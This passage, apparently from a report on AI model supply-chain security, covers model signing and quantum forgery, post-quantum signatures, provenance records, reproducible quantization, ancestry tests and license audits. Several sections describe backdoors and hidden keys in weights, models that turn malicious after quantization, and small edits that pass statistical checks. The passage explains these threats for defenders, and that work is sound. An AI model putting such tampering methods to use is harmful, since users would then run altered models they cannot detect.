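The signature also reveals only changes made after signing. A malicious employee could alter a model between the end of training and its release, and the company would then sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore advises signing as soon as training ends, and again at publication. Both signatures will still be valid if the training itself produced a backdoor or left a cryptographic key hidden in the weights.

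CoSAI sometimes overstates the benefits of signing. It claims that with signing, the risk of a malicious registry altering a model is "completely eliminated". This is true only for users who verify the signature, and signing doesn't stop a registry from serving an old signed version. CoSAI also states, without giving a legal argument, that signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence. A signature could equally help a claimant prove who released a faulty model.

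Signatures are still very useful for narrower purposes, such as detecting changes made to a model after its release. After an incident, they can also show which company released the file.

### How a quantum computer could forge a signature

The signatures in common use depend on it being hard to work out a private key from the public one. In the toy RSA example earlier, the public key was 33 and 3, and the private key was 7. To find the private key, an attacker first factors 33 into 3 × 11, then subtracts 1 from each factor and multiplies the results to get 2 × 10 = 20. The attacker then looks for a number that, multiplied by the 3 in the public key, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, which is 7 because 3 × 7 = 21.

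The attacker can now sign anything. For an altered file with a hash of 5, they compute 5⁷ = 78,125, divide by 33 and use the remainder, 14, as the signature. A user checks the signature by computing 14³ = 2,744 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the file's hash, so the forged signature verifies.

Model signing more often uses elliptic curves, which depend on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. A simple version is to find which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, because 3⁴ = 81. Trial and error works for numbers this small, but ordinary computers have no practical method for the sizes in real use. Chen explains in *Securing the Future* that quantum computers threaten both factoring and discrete logarithms. They threaten the signature on the manifest much more than the SHA-256 hashes in it.

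Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, describes a "harvest-now, forge-later" threat, in which an attacker collects signed models today, waits for a large quantum computer, and then forges signatures on counterfeit versions. Campbell argues that models in defense, healthcare and infrastructure may stay in use for many years, so their signatures need to remain secure for at least as long.

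The phrase copies "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an attacker records encrypted data today to read it in the future. The comparison is only partly right. Nobody can protect encrypted data once an attacker has a copy, but a forger gains little from collecting models early, because they need only the public key, which is normally still available later. Developers can also replace old signatures with stronger ones in time, without changing the weights, because an OMS signature is a separate file.

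Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that organizations have been slower to adopt post-quantum signatures than post-quantum encryption because encryption is more urgent. Campbell's argument is strongest for models that nobody will re-sign, for instance because the developer has closed down, and for devices whose owners can't update the public key. In those cases the signature has to be strong enough from the start.

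### Post-quantum and hybrid signatures

For post-quantum signatures, Campbell recommends ML-DSA for everyday use and SLH-DSA for records that have to last. Both are standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Signature | Size | What its security depends on | Could a large quantum computer forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with the P-256 curve | About 71 bytes | Discrete logarithms | Yes |
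| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | Structured lattices | No practical attack known |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 16,224 bytes | Hash functions | No practical attack known |

The larger sizes hardly matter for models, though they can be a problem for websites, which send signatures with every new connection. For a 440-megabyte model, Campbell calculates that the signatures and certificates for everyday use total about 11.8 kilobytes, or less than 0.003% of the file. The calculation is convincing, but Campbell hasn't tested the proposed signing system in practice.

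Campbell proposes that developers use hybrid signatures during the transition, signing the same data with both ECDSA and ML-DSA. An attacker would have to forge both signatures. Older software that understands only ECDSA could still check the ECDSA signature, but it would not protect its users from a quantum attack.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a thousand or more dimensions, and finding certain short distances in it is extremely hard. ML-DSA uses lattices with extra algebraic structure to keep its keys and signatures fairly small, and the attack exploits that structure.

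CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes the attack as quasi-polynomial. The work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. For example, when *n* is 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial, *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, has 31 digits, while 2ⁿ has 309.

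Those formulas omit factors that make the attack impractically slow at the sizes used in practice. ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and becomes more secure by combining more lattice components, whereas the attack's advantage appears as *n* grows. CIRG estimated that breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need much less work, though they are also far from feasible.

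CIRG expects the attack to improve, but nobody knows whether improvements will ever threaten the standard. It advises continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that one algorithm can quickly replace another. A far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires could break today's RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, so staying with them would be riskier than switching.

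The next day, Ryan told organizations already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, and those planning to adopt it to wait for guidance from standards bodies. NIST (2026) gave that guidance on December 3, saying it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk systems.

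NIST was also responding to a warning from the day before. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their transition.

Campbell's hybrid of ECDSA and ML-DSA is good insurance against an attack on ML-DSA that runs on ordinary computers. A recent attack on HAWK, another lattice-based signature that NIST was considering, shows that this could happen. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke a small test version of HAWK. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), recovering keys that would let an attacker sign took a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers then withdrew it, as Wetmore (2026) reports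 in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

The hybrid would help little against a practical quantum attack on ML-DSA, because a quantum computer large enough for that attack could almost certainly forge the ECDSA signature too. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For models, a developer could pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, which, unlike ML-DSA, uses no lattices. The two signatures total less than 20 kilobytes, and the developer needs to create them only once per release. The signing software would first need to add support for these schemes, since every example in its October 2025 documentation of signing with a key the developer holds uses elliptic curves.

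## How a model's origin and ancestry are recorded

A company that downloads a 4-bit customer-service model may want to know who published the file, how the publisher made it, and which earlier model it came from. A digital signature can confirm only who published it. The company needs records from the publisher or tests of the weights to learn the rest.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a publisher can validly sign a file and describe it as a fine-tuned Llama 3 even though they started from another company's model.

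### A provenance record for a fine-tuned model

The open-source framework in-toto provides a common format for attestations, which are signed statements about software. Each statement has a subject, identified by its hash, and a predicate, which is the claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines a predicate for provenance that covers where, when and how a file was produced.

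SLSA calls the production process a build. In ordinary software, a build platform turns source code into a program. Fine-tuning fits the same pattern, because a training platform takes a base model, some data and a script, and produces new weights. Suppose a bank fine-tunes Llama 3 on its customer-service chats, using a cloud company's training platform. The record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Sample entry | How far a user can rely on it |
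|---|---|---|
| Subject | support.safetensors, SHA-256 2cf24dba… | The user recomputes the hash |
| Build type | The platform's standard fine-tuning procedure | The user compares it with the expected procedure |
| External parameters | Base model: Llama 3 8B; data: support-chats; script: train.py; passes over the data: 3 | The user must compare them with the expected values |
| Internal parameters | Eight GPUs | Optional; the user trusts the platform |
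| Resolved dependencies | Base weights 486ea462…; data 9f86d081…; script a41c07e2… | Anyone with the files can check the hashes, but the list may be incomplete |
| Builder | The platform's identifier | The user checks that this signer may sign for this platform |
| Run times | June 2, 09:00 to 15:40 | Optional; the user trusts the platform |
| Signature | The platform's signature on the whole statement | The user verifies it with the platform's public key |

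The external parameters need the most attention, because the bank chose them and the platform doesn't vouch for them. SLSA requires users to check them and recommends rejecting any unfamiliar field. For example, if the record had an unexpected parameter called "extra_weights", the user's software should reject the model even if the signature is valid.

Most of the other entries are only as reliable as the platform, which in SLSA includes the hardware and the people running the service. Users must therefore accept only particular pairs of signer and platform, such as Google signing for Google Cloud Build, but not GitHub signing for it. If a developer trains a model on its own machines and signs the record itself, the record is little more than the developer's own claim with a signature attached.

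The list of dependencies may also be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at Level 3 of its build requirements. If the training script downloads a second dataset partway through, the record should list it but can still be valid without it.

Provenance could help someone who suspects a hidden key, because it identifies the exact script that produced the weights. If the script wrote 16 extra bytes into a tensor, a reader could find that step. But SLSA doesn't require anyone to read the script, and the bank may not publish it.

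### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials for the bank's model would list the base model, the datasets and the software libraries, with their versions. It describes what a system contains, but it overlaps with the SLSA record, which describes one run on one platform.

Governments have started to ask for such lists. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners issued guidance on them. According to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, *AI Bills of Materials (AI BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), the list should cover models, training and fine-tuning data, software, infrastructure and outside services. The firm describes provenance as the companion record of who modified the model, how they tested it and how they tracked the changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a June policy memo, proposes steps policymakers could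 take immediately and a path toward a future standard, which suggests the industry has not yet agreed on one.

The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the parts of ordinary software. The Linux Foundation's SPDX 3.0 has profiles for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has component types for both.

Filling in the lists is harder than designing them. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* describes three pilot projects at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In the first, the researchers designed a long form with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. Many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and the form took too much work to fill in by hand at scale.

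The researchers then tried the form on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publishers had never released. The researchers recommended recording the source of each answer and how much confidence it deserves, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

For the third pilot, the researchers replaced much of the form with automated checks and tested them on a 4-bit version of gpt-oss-20b. The checks blocked an unsafe pickle file and a weight file in which the researchers had changed a single byte. Their list of threats includes payloads hidden in the bits of a tensor, which could in principle include a key. The related fields record checksums and statistics such as the mean and variance of each tensor. A checksum would reveal a key added after the developer computed the checksum, but not one already present.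 Whether the statistics would reveal a key depends on how the key was stored. Overwriting eight 16-bit weights with a 16-byte key would probably create some abnormally large values, but hiding the key in the last bit of 128 weights would barely affect the mean or variance.

### Campbell's model bill of materials

In the paper that proposes hybrid signatures for models, Campbell also proposes a model bill of materials called MBOM-PQC. It has seven components:

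1. the model's name, version, architecture, owner and intended use
2. the pre-training datasets, with their sources, licenses and hashes
3. the earlier models it builds on, with their signatures and known vulnerabilities
4. the fine-tuning data, scripts, settings and random seeds
5. the hardware and software used for training
6. the packaging for deployment, including the libraries the model needs
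7. the signatures, certificates and other data that protect the record, including post-quantum signatures.

None of the seven has a field for keys or ciphers inside the weights. Campbell's "cryptographic integrity" component covers only the cryptography that protects the model and its record from outside.

Campbell compares MBOM-PQC with seven existing frameworks on twelve points and gives it full marks on all of them. SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 do much worse:

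| Point of comparison | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies of the deployment package | Full | Full |
| Earlier models, with known vulnerabilities | Partial | Full |
| Model metadata; cryptographic integrity fields | Partial | Partial |
| Pre-training data; fine-tuning artifacts; training environment; lifecycle attestation | None | None |
| Post-quantum signing; hybrid signatures | None | None |
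| Maturity model for organizations; mapping to governance policies | None | None |

Some of these marks look too harsh. Both formats can describe datasets, so "none" for pre-training data is hard to defend, although a field for naming a dataset doesn't establish where the data came from. The text around the table doesn't justify the individual marks.

The Johns Hopkins researchers compared the same two versions in October 2025 using their own list of fields. They found that SPDX was the closer match to what AI needs and that CycloneDX was still mostly about ordinary software, whereas Campbell rates CycloneDX slightly higher. They also found that neither format has a counterpart to a signature bundle covering the whole release, whereas Campbell gives both partial credit for cryptographic fields. The two lists cover different things, so neither ranking is a neutral measure of the formats.

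The choice of points also favors MBOM-PQC. Two of the twelve concern post-quantum signatures, its main selling point, but a company could already keep such a signature in a separate file next to an SPDX or CycloneDX list. Another point is a maturity model for organizations, which Campbell proposes separately and which isn't part of the bill of materials. The model has five levels, and an organization's weakest area sets its level. An organization that scores 95%, 92%, 88% and 93% in the four areas is at Level 4, because Level 5 requires at least 95% in each.

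Full marks also mean only that the design has a field for the relevant information. The journal *Systems* published the paper in May 2026 as a "Hypothesis", and Campbell leaves testing to future work, starting with about five public models. Campbell concedes that many developers don't release the information needed to fill in the fields, and that the full design may be excessive for models used for less than a year.

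### Why a signature doesn't carry over to a quantized copy

People who run models on their own computers mostly use quantized copies, usually made by someone other than the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines the resulting gap between the model the developer signs and the file people use.

Suppose Meta signs Llama 3 and a volunteer publishes a 4-bit version. Meta's signature doesn't cover the new file, or any other modified version. The volunteer can sign the copy, but that signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor, so it wouldn't show whether they had quantized Meta's weights faithfully.

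To find out whether a quantized model was made from the stated original, somebody has to quantize the original again and compare the hashes. Programmers already do this with ordinary software and call it a reproducible build. More than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system come out identical when people rebuild them.

For models, Liu and Tsai propose that whoever does the quantizing sign a list of everything that went into it:

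- the hash of the full-precision weights
- the recipe, which gives the number format of each tensor
- the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text
- the build environment, meaning the version of the quantizing software, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.

Independent rebuilders would use the list to repeat the work and publish signed results in a public log like Sigstore's. Ordinary users could look up the results without rebuilding anything. The tool ggufpacker can already rebuild files exactly if its users packaged the inputs beforehand.

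### Why the same weights can give different files

The popular 4-bit GGUF formats divide the weights into blocks. Each weight becomes a whole number from 0 to 15, called a code, and each block has a scale. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight, though some formats also add an offset. For example, with a scale of 0.1, the code 7 stands for 0.7. The software searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and when two scales are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks.

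Some programs multiply and add in a single step and round only the result, while others also round after the multiplication. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and computes 1.3 × 1.7 − 2.2. It gets 0 if it rounds 2.21 to 2.2 before subtracting, and 0.01 if it does everything in one step.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, using llama.cpp with its default settings. The results differed between the two machines for three of the four formats they tried. When Liu and Tsai turned off single-step arithmetic with a compiler setting, all four matched.

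The setting had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without, a difference within the margin of error. Another developer had already proposed this change to llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

### How many copies can outsiders rebuild?

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained model weights, none recorded the build environment, so none met the paper's standard for independent verification.

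A score of zero is less serious than it sounds, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a publisher could only have recorded it in the model card. For 148 of the repositories, the full-precision weights and any calibration file appeared to be available, and 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release. Someone determined to rebuild a file can also guess the missing settings and check whether the hashes match.

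Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, comparing the tensors rather than the metadata. All four repositories belong to one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers do.

| Information used | Files rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|
| Published weights, calibration file and model card | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe and compiler setting, on a PC with an x86 processor | 7 of 8 |
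| The same, plus the recipe and compiler setting, on an Apple computer with an Arm processor | 5 of 8 |

The recipe was missing because a label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully describe a file. The publisher had kept some tensors in more precise formats than the label implies. Liu and Tsai could rebuild none of the 23 published versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model from the label alone, but they rebuilt all 23 when they copied the number formats from the files' headers.

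The file they couldn't rebuild on either machine came from an older llama.cpp release, which tailors its code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. None of the six configurations they tried produced a matching file.

Rebuilders also need the publisher's exact calibration file. Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate one from the same text and model, but none of the 186 entries exactly matched the original. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the regenerated file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

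### What could hide in the rounding differences

A more lenient check would accept small differences as rounding noise, but it could also miss tampering. Liu and Tsai found that if their statistical test had to allow for all the build environments they had measured, an attacker could move about two million randomly chosen codes up or down by one in the 1.5-billion-parameter model without being detected.

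A careful attacker needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai altered the numbers that represent a single word, keeping every change small enough to pass the test. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

A cryptographic key would be even easier to hide. An attacker could store each of the 128 bits of an AES-128 key in the last bit of a different code. This would change at most 128 codes by one step each, and all of them would fit in one of the format's 256-weight blocks.

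Spot checks wouldn't reliably find the key either. If *m* of a file's *N* blocks have changed and a verifier rebuilds *k* blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one changed block is at least 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them have changed, rebuilding about 810,000 gives a 95% chance of finding one. If only one has changed, the chance is *k*/*N*, so the verifier has to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance.

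An exact rebuild reveals even a single changed bit, which is a strong reason to make quantization reproducible rather than try to judge which differences are harmless.

### What rebuilding takes for granted

The method assumes that the signed original is trustworthy, that nobody can forge its signature or find two files with the same hash, and that at least one rebuilder is honest. The list must also include every input that affects the result, and Liu and Tsai treat its completeness as something to test. For files that nobody can rebuild, they suggest secure hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This fallback also assumes that the hardware isolates the program, that nobody can forge its statements, and that someone has separately approved the program.

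The weakest point is trusting the original model. Other researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization. Rebuilding the quantized copy from such a model would reproduce the malicious copy exactly, and the hashes would match. They would also match if the developer had hidden a key in the original and it survived quantization. A publisher could also choose a harmful calibration file, and rebuilding would show only that the publisher had used it.

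The "original" in these tests is usually the publisher's own 16-bit conversion of the developer's release. Liu and Tsai reproduced that conversion exactly for one Qwen model but didn't test it on others. Nearly all the models they studied were from the Qwen family, and they didn't cover methods that quantize on GPUs.

Existing standards don't require enough information to rebuild a model. SLSA allows the calibration file to be listed as a dependency and compiler settings as parameters, but requires neither. One developer's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, records hashes of the original model, the quantized copy and the quantizing program. It also records the error allowed in each layer, but an attacker could make small, targeted changes within that limit.

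### Inferring ancestry from the weights

When the records are missing or false, the weights themselves can provide evidence of a model's ancestry. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights tend to be much closer to its parent's than to those of a separately trained model. If three of the parent's weights are 0.73, −0.21 and 0.40, the fine-tuned model might have 0.74, −0.21 and 0.39 in the same places, while an unrelated model might have −0.12, 0.58 and 0.05.

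Casper and colleagues review methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Such a test could expose a publisher who lied about the base model. Comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping a whole registry takes far more. The Hugging Face Hub's 3.27 million repositories would make more than five trillion pairs, although software could skip many of them, for example by comparing only models of the same size.

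Current tests also handle some kinds of ancestry badly. Most look for only one parent, but people often merge several models by averaging their weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, so the two may have entirely different weights and architectures. Casper and colleagues mention a recent method that compares models without needing their weights, which may help with distillation. Someone can also alter a model's weights to hide its ancestry.

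### Watermarks and proofs of training

A developer can prepare for such disputes by adding a watermark to the model before release. Some watermarks are unusual responses to particular inputs, and others are faint patterns of noise spread across the weights. Watermarks that depend on special software for generating text offer little protection in open-weights models, because users can switch that software off.

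Watermarks for tracing a model's output can also become undetectable after ordinary modifications such as quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing less important weights), according to Casper and colleagues. Some watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but distillation or a combination of modifications can still remove them. Researchers lack a standard test for comparing how well watermarks survive modification.

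Watermarking also affects the search for cryptographic content, because it gives developers a legitimate reason to hide information in weights. A tool that flagged every deliberate pattern would flag watermarks as well as keys.

Proofs of training would provide much stronger evidence than a signed record. These cryptographic methods let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the data, for example that the run used no documents of a certain kind. In principle, a proof covering the whole run could also show that nobody edited the weights afterward, but it wouldn't rule out a cipher that the developer deliberately trained the model to compute.

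For now, proofs of training require too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data. Existing methods also mostly prove simple facts, such as whether the training data included a particular item, and many safety procedures are too complicated to express this way. Casper and colleagues expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche cases, even if they become practical.

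Developers rarely report using any of these techniques. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of watermarks, ancestry tests or proofs of training. Some developers may use them without reporting it.

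## How model licenses are reviewed

A model's ancestry also affects its license, because a developer who modifies someone else's model can't give users more rights than the original license allows. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), from the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, gives the example of models that were trained using Llama but released under an Apache license. Meta's terms for Llama don't permit this, so the Apache license isn't valid.

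A reviewer has to find out which license covers the weights, and whether the code and training data have separate licenses. If a file has no license, its owner keeps all rights, even if anyone can download it. The reviewer then checks whether the license prohibits the company's intended use, and what it requires if the company gives the model or a modified version to others.

License terms can differ between versions of the same model. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, is the first Gemma under the Apache 2.0 license, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). Earlier versions keep Google's own stricter terms. Meta's Llama 3 license, which Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) quoted in a conference talk, barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models. The Llama 4 license allows this if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

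### Four licenses compared

Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 come from ordinary software and allow almost any use, including selling the model. Some AI developers write their own licenses instead, such as Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and the license for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a Chinese model from 2026. Other licenses, such as Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* for versions before Gemma 4, mainly restrict how people use the model. These types overlap, since Meta's license also has a use policy.

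| License | Uses it bars | Who needs separate permission | Duties when passing the model on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Nobody | Include the license text and copyright notice |
| Llama 4 | Those in Meta's use policy, and illegal uses | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Include the license and a notice file; display "Built with Llama" |
| Gemma, before version 4 | Those in Google's prohibited use policy, and illegal uses | Nobody | Include the terms and a notice file; mark changed files; write the use restrictions into the agreement with recipients |
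| Kimi K3 | Illegal uses | Companies that sell access to models, if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | Include the license text and copyright notice; display "Kimi K3" in very large products |

Whether a company exceeds a limit depends on how the license defines it. Meta counts users in the month before Llama 4's release, so a company that passed 700 million a year later wouldn't need permission. Moonshot AI counts the revenue of the whole group, so a bank with a small business selling access to AI models could exceed the limit on its banking revenue alone. The bank could still use Kimi K3 internally, because the license exempts internal use from both the permission and display rules.

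Meta and Google can end the license of anyone who breaks its terms, and the licensee must then delete the model. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no obvious way to restrict a copy running on someone else's machine.

All four licenses provide the model "as is", without warranty. A company that found a hidden key in the weights would therefore have little basis for a claim under the license, although local law may limit such disclaimers.

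### Why open weights need not be open source

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, has a separate definition of open source AI. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

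Llama 4 doesn't meet this definition. Its license restricts use, and Meta describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products.

A permissive license doesn't by itself make a model fully open source. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) called the model open source. Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) reports that Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, agreed that the license was open source but said that the model wasn't fully so, because Meta had released only the weights. Brock is right under the Open Source Initiative's definition. But for a company that only wants to run the model in a product, the Apache license probably matters more than the missing training code.

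Some critics want the definition of open source AI to require all the training data, so that others can reproduce the model and check it for security problems. The Open Source Initiative rejects this requirement in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* because it would limit open source AI to models trained only on open data, which the organization expects to be a tiny niche. RedMonk argues that people shouldn't apply the term "open source" to AI at all.

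### A worked example

Suppose an American bank fine-tunes Llama 4 Scout on its customer-service chats. It then finds another developer's version of Scout that is better at Spanish, and merges the two models. The other developer had trained that version on answers from Gemma 3, to copy Gemma's Spanish, and uploaded it with the license tag "apache-2.0". The bank builds the merged model into an online assistant for its customers.

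While the bank is only testing its fine-tuned model internally, it has to follow Meta's use policy but doesn't have to display anything. Under Meta's license, the bank owns its changes but still needs Meta's permission to use the underlying model.

The merge probably adds Google's terms. Google's definition of a Gemma derivative includes any model trained on Gemma's output to "perform similarly to Gemma". That covers the other developer's model and, most likely, a merged model containing it. The Apache tag is therefore wrong, because it omits both Meta's terms and Google's.

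More duties apply once customers can use the assistant:

- From Meta's license, the bank must display "Built with Llama", for instance on an "about" page, and provide a copy of the license. If it gives the model a name, the name must begin with "Llama".
- From Google's terms, the bank must write the use restrictions into its customer agreement and provide a copy of the terms. Google counts an online service as distribution, so the bank can't avoid this by keeping the weights on its own servers. It doesn't need to supply the notice file, which Google requires only when someone hands over the model itself.
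- The bank can license its own application code as it likes, but that license doesn't replace the terms on the model.

The bank would easily find Meta's terms, because it started from Llama. It could miss Google's terms, because only the other developer knows where the Spanish training text came from. Most ancestry tests wouldn't reveal the link to Gemma either, because the other developer used only text from Gemma in its model.

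Llama 4's use policy withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union. Scout is one of those models, so a French bank would have had to stop its review at the beginning. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of license texts, includes the policy. Meta's main license refers to the policy but doesn't contain the exclusion, so someone who read only the license would miss it.

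The Open Source Initiative leaves open whether model weights need a license at all or are "free by their nature", and expects the legal system to make this clearer over time. A cautious reviewer would follow the license terms anyway.

### Where license tags come from

The license shown on a Hugging Face page is whatever the uploader entered. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can pick a common license from a dropdown menu, or enter "other" and add a custom license's name and link. Even when "other" is the correct tag, a reviewer has to read the linked text to learn the license's terms.

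RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and found that almost 70% listed no license. Many of these are probably experiments that nobody else uses, but a company that wants to use one has no clear permission to do so. Among the models with a license, Apache was about 2.5 times as common as MIT, the next most popular. OpenRAIL, a family of AI licenses with use restrictions, came third.

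The tag also doesn't always show which terms apply to a particular company. In March 2026, users noticed that Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, was based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor hadn't mentioned this at launch but later confirmed it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot AI said Cursor used the model through an authorized commercial partnership. An outsider comparing Composer 2 with Kimi's public license couldn't have known what that partnership allowed.

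### How often license terms get lost

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have published three large audits of licenses on Hugging Face and in GitHub projects that use its models. They used Hugging Face's metadata to link datasets to the models trained on them. They then searched GitHub for Python files that mention those models, checked that the code loads them, and identified each project's license with the tool ScanCode.

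*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application. Of 232,270 chains, 62.3% included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared license. Of the other 87,639 chains, 37.5% lost at least one type of license term along the way.

Applications kept permissive terms in 95.1% of cases, but kept each type of restrictive term in less than 7%. Share-alike terms, which require modified versions to keep the same conditions, were kept in 739 of 15,678 chains. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a license that restricts its uses, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a known license had dropped that type of license.

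The loss of license terms between datasets and models is harder to interpret, because it is still unsettled whether a dataset's license binds a model trained on it. The popular model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 tag, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no license and three have share-alike terms. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Jewitt and colleagues argue that applications inherit this kind of risk. But the ruling concerned copies that Anthropic had acquired, so it doesn't show that a company using someone else's model would be liable.

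In an earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, the group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for outright conflicts between licenses. They collected metadata on 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets, then traced the more popular models into 136,375 GitHub repositories. They checked each pair of licenses against a compatibility table they had extended to cover AI licenses, and compared the results with those from two existing tables.

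| Link | Conflicts with the extended table | With the EU's table | With a table from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on cases where the model had an AI-specific license and the application a permissive one. These made up 84.9% of the conflicts between models and applications. Jewitt and colleagues treat them as violations because the application seems to have dropped the model's restrictions. But they note that AI licenses commonly let developers choose another license for their own code, provided they include the model's terms. Many GitHub projects also contain only code that downloads a model. The figure is therefore better evidence that license labels don't match than that developers broke the licenses.

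Even when a model's permissive license tag is correct, the license text is often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models with MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD tags. Only 4.2% included the full license text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study. Large organizations did no better, with both present in only 7 of the 462 models and datasets from 15 leading publishers. The problem also occurs in newer models. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, the user namton1727 asked Google to add the license file to a Gemma 4 repository.

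Jewitt and colleagues warn that without these files, reuse may fall outside the license. This seems too strict when the owner chose the license tag, because the people who must include the text are those who pass copies on, and they can add the standard text themselves. The missing copyright notices are a bigger problem, since users can't preserve a notice they never received. Even when a model had both the license text and a copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications preserved the notice.

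All the findings that start from a dataset come from a limited sample. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and the researchers concentrated on popular ones, so the rest may be better or worse.

### What license tools read

ScanCode compares the text in a project's files with more than 32,000 license texts and variants. Other tools, such as FOSSology and Black Duck, follow the lists of packages a program depends on and flag conflicting licenses. They don't follow a path from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model and then to an application on GitHub, and in July 2026 the Queen's University researchers knew of no tool that did. None of these tools examines the numbers in a tensor, so a key hidden in the weights wouldn't affect their results.

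The researchers built a prototype, LicenseRec, that finds conflicts and suggests a compatible license for the application. It found a compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. It can't help when, for example, someone builds a commercial product on a noncommercial model, because relicensing the product doesn't change the model's terms. LicenseRec also relies on the tags and on ScanCode, so it gives wrong answers when the tags are wrong.

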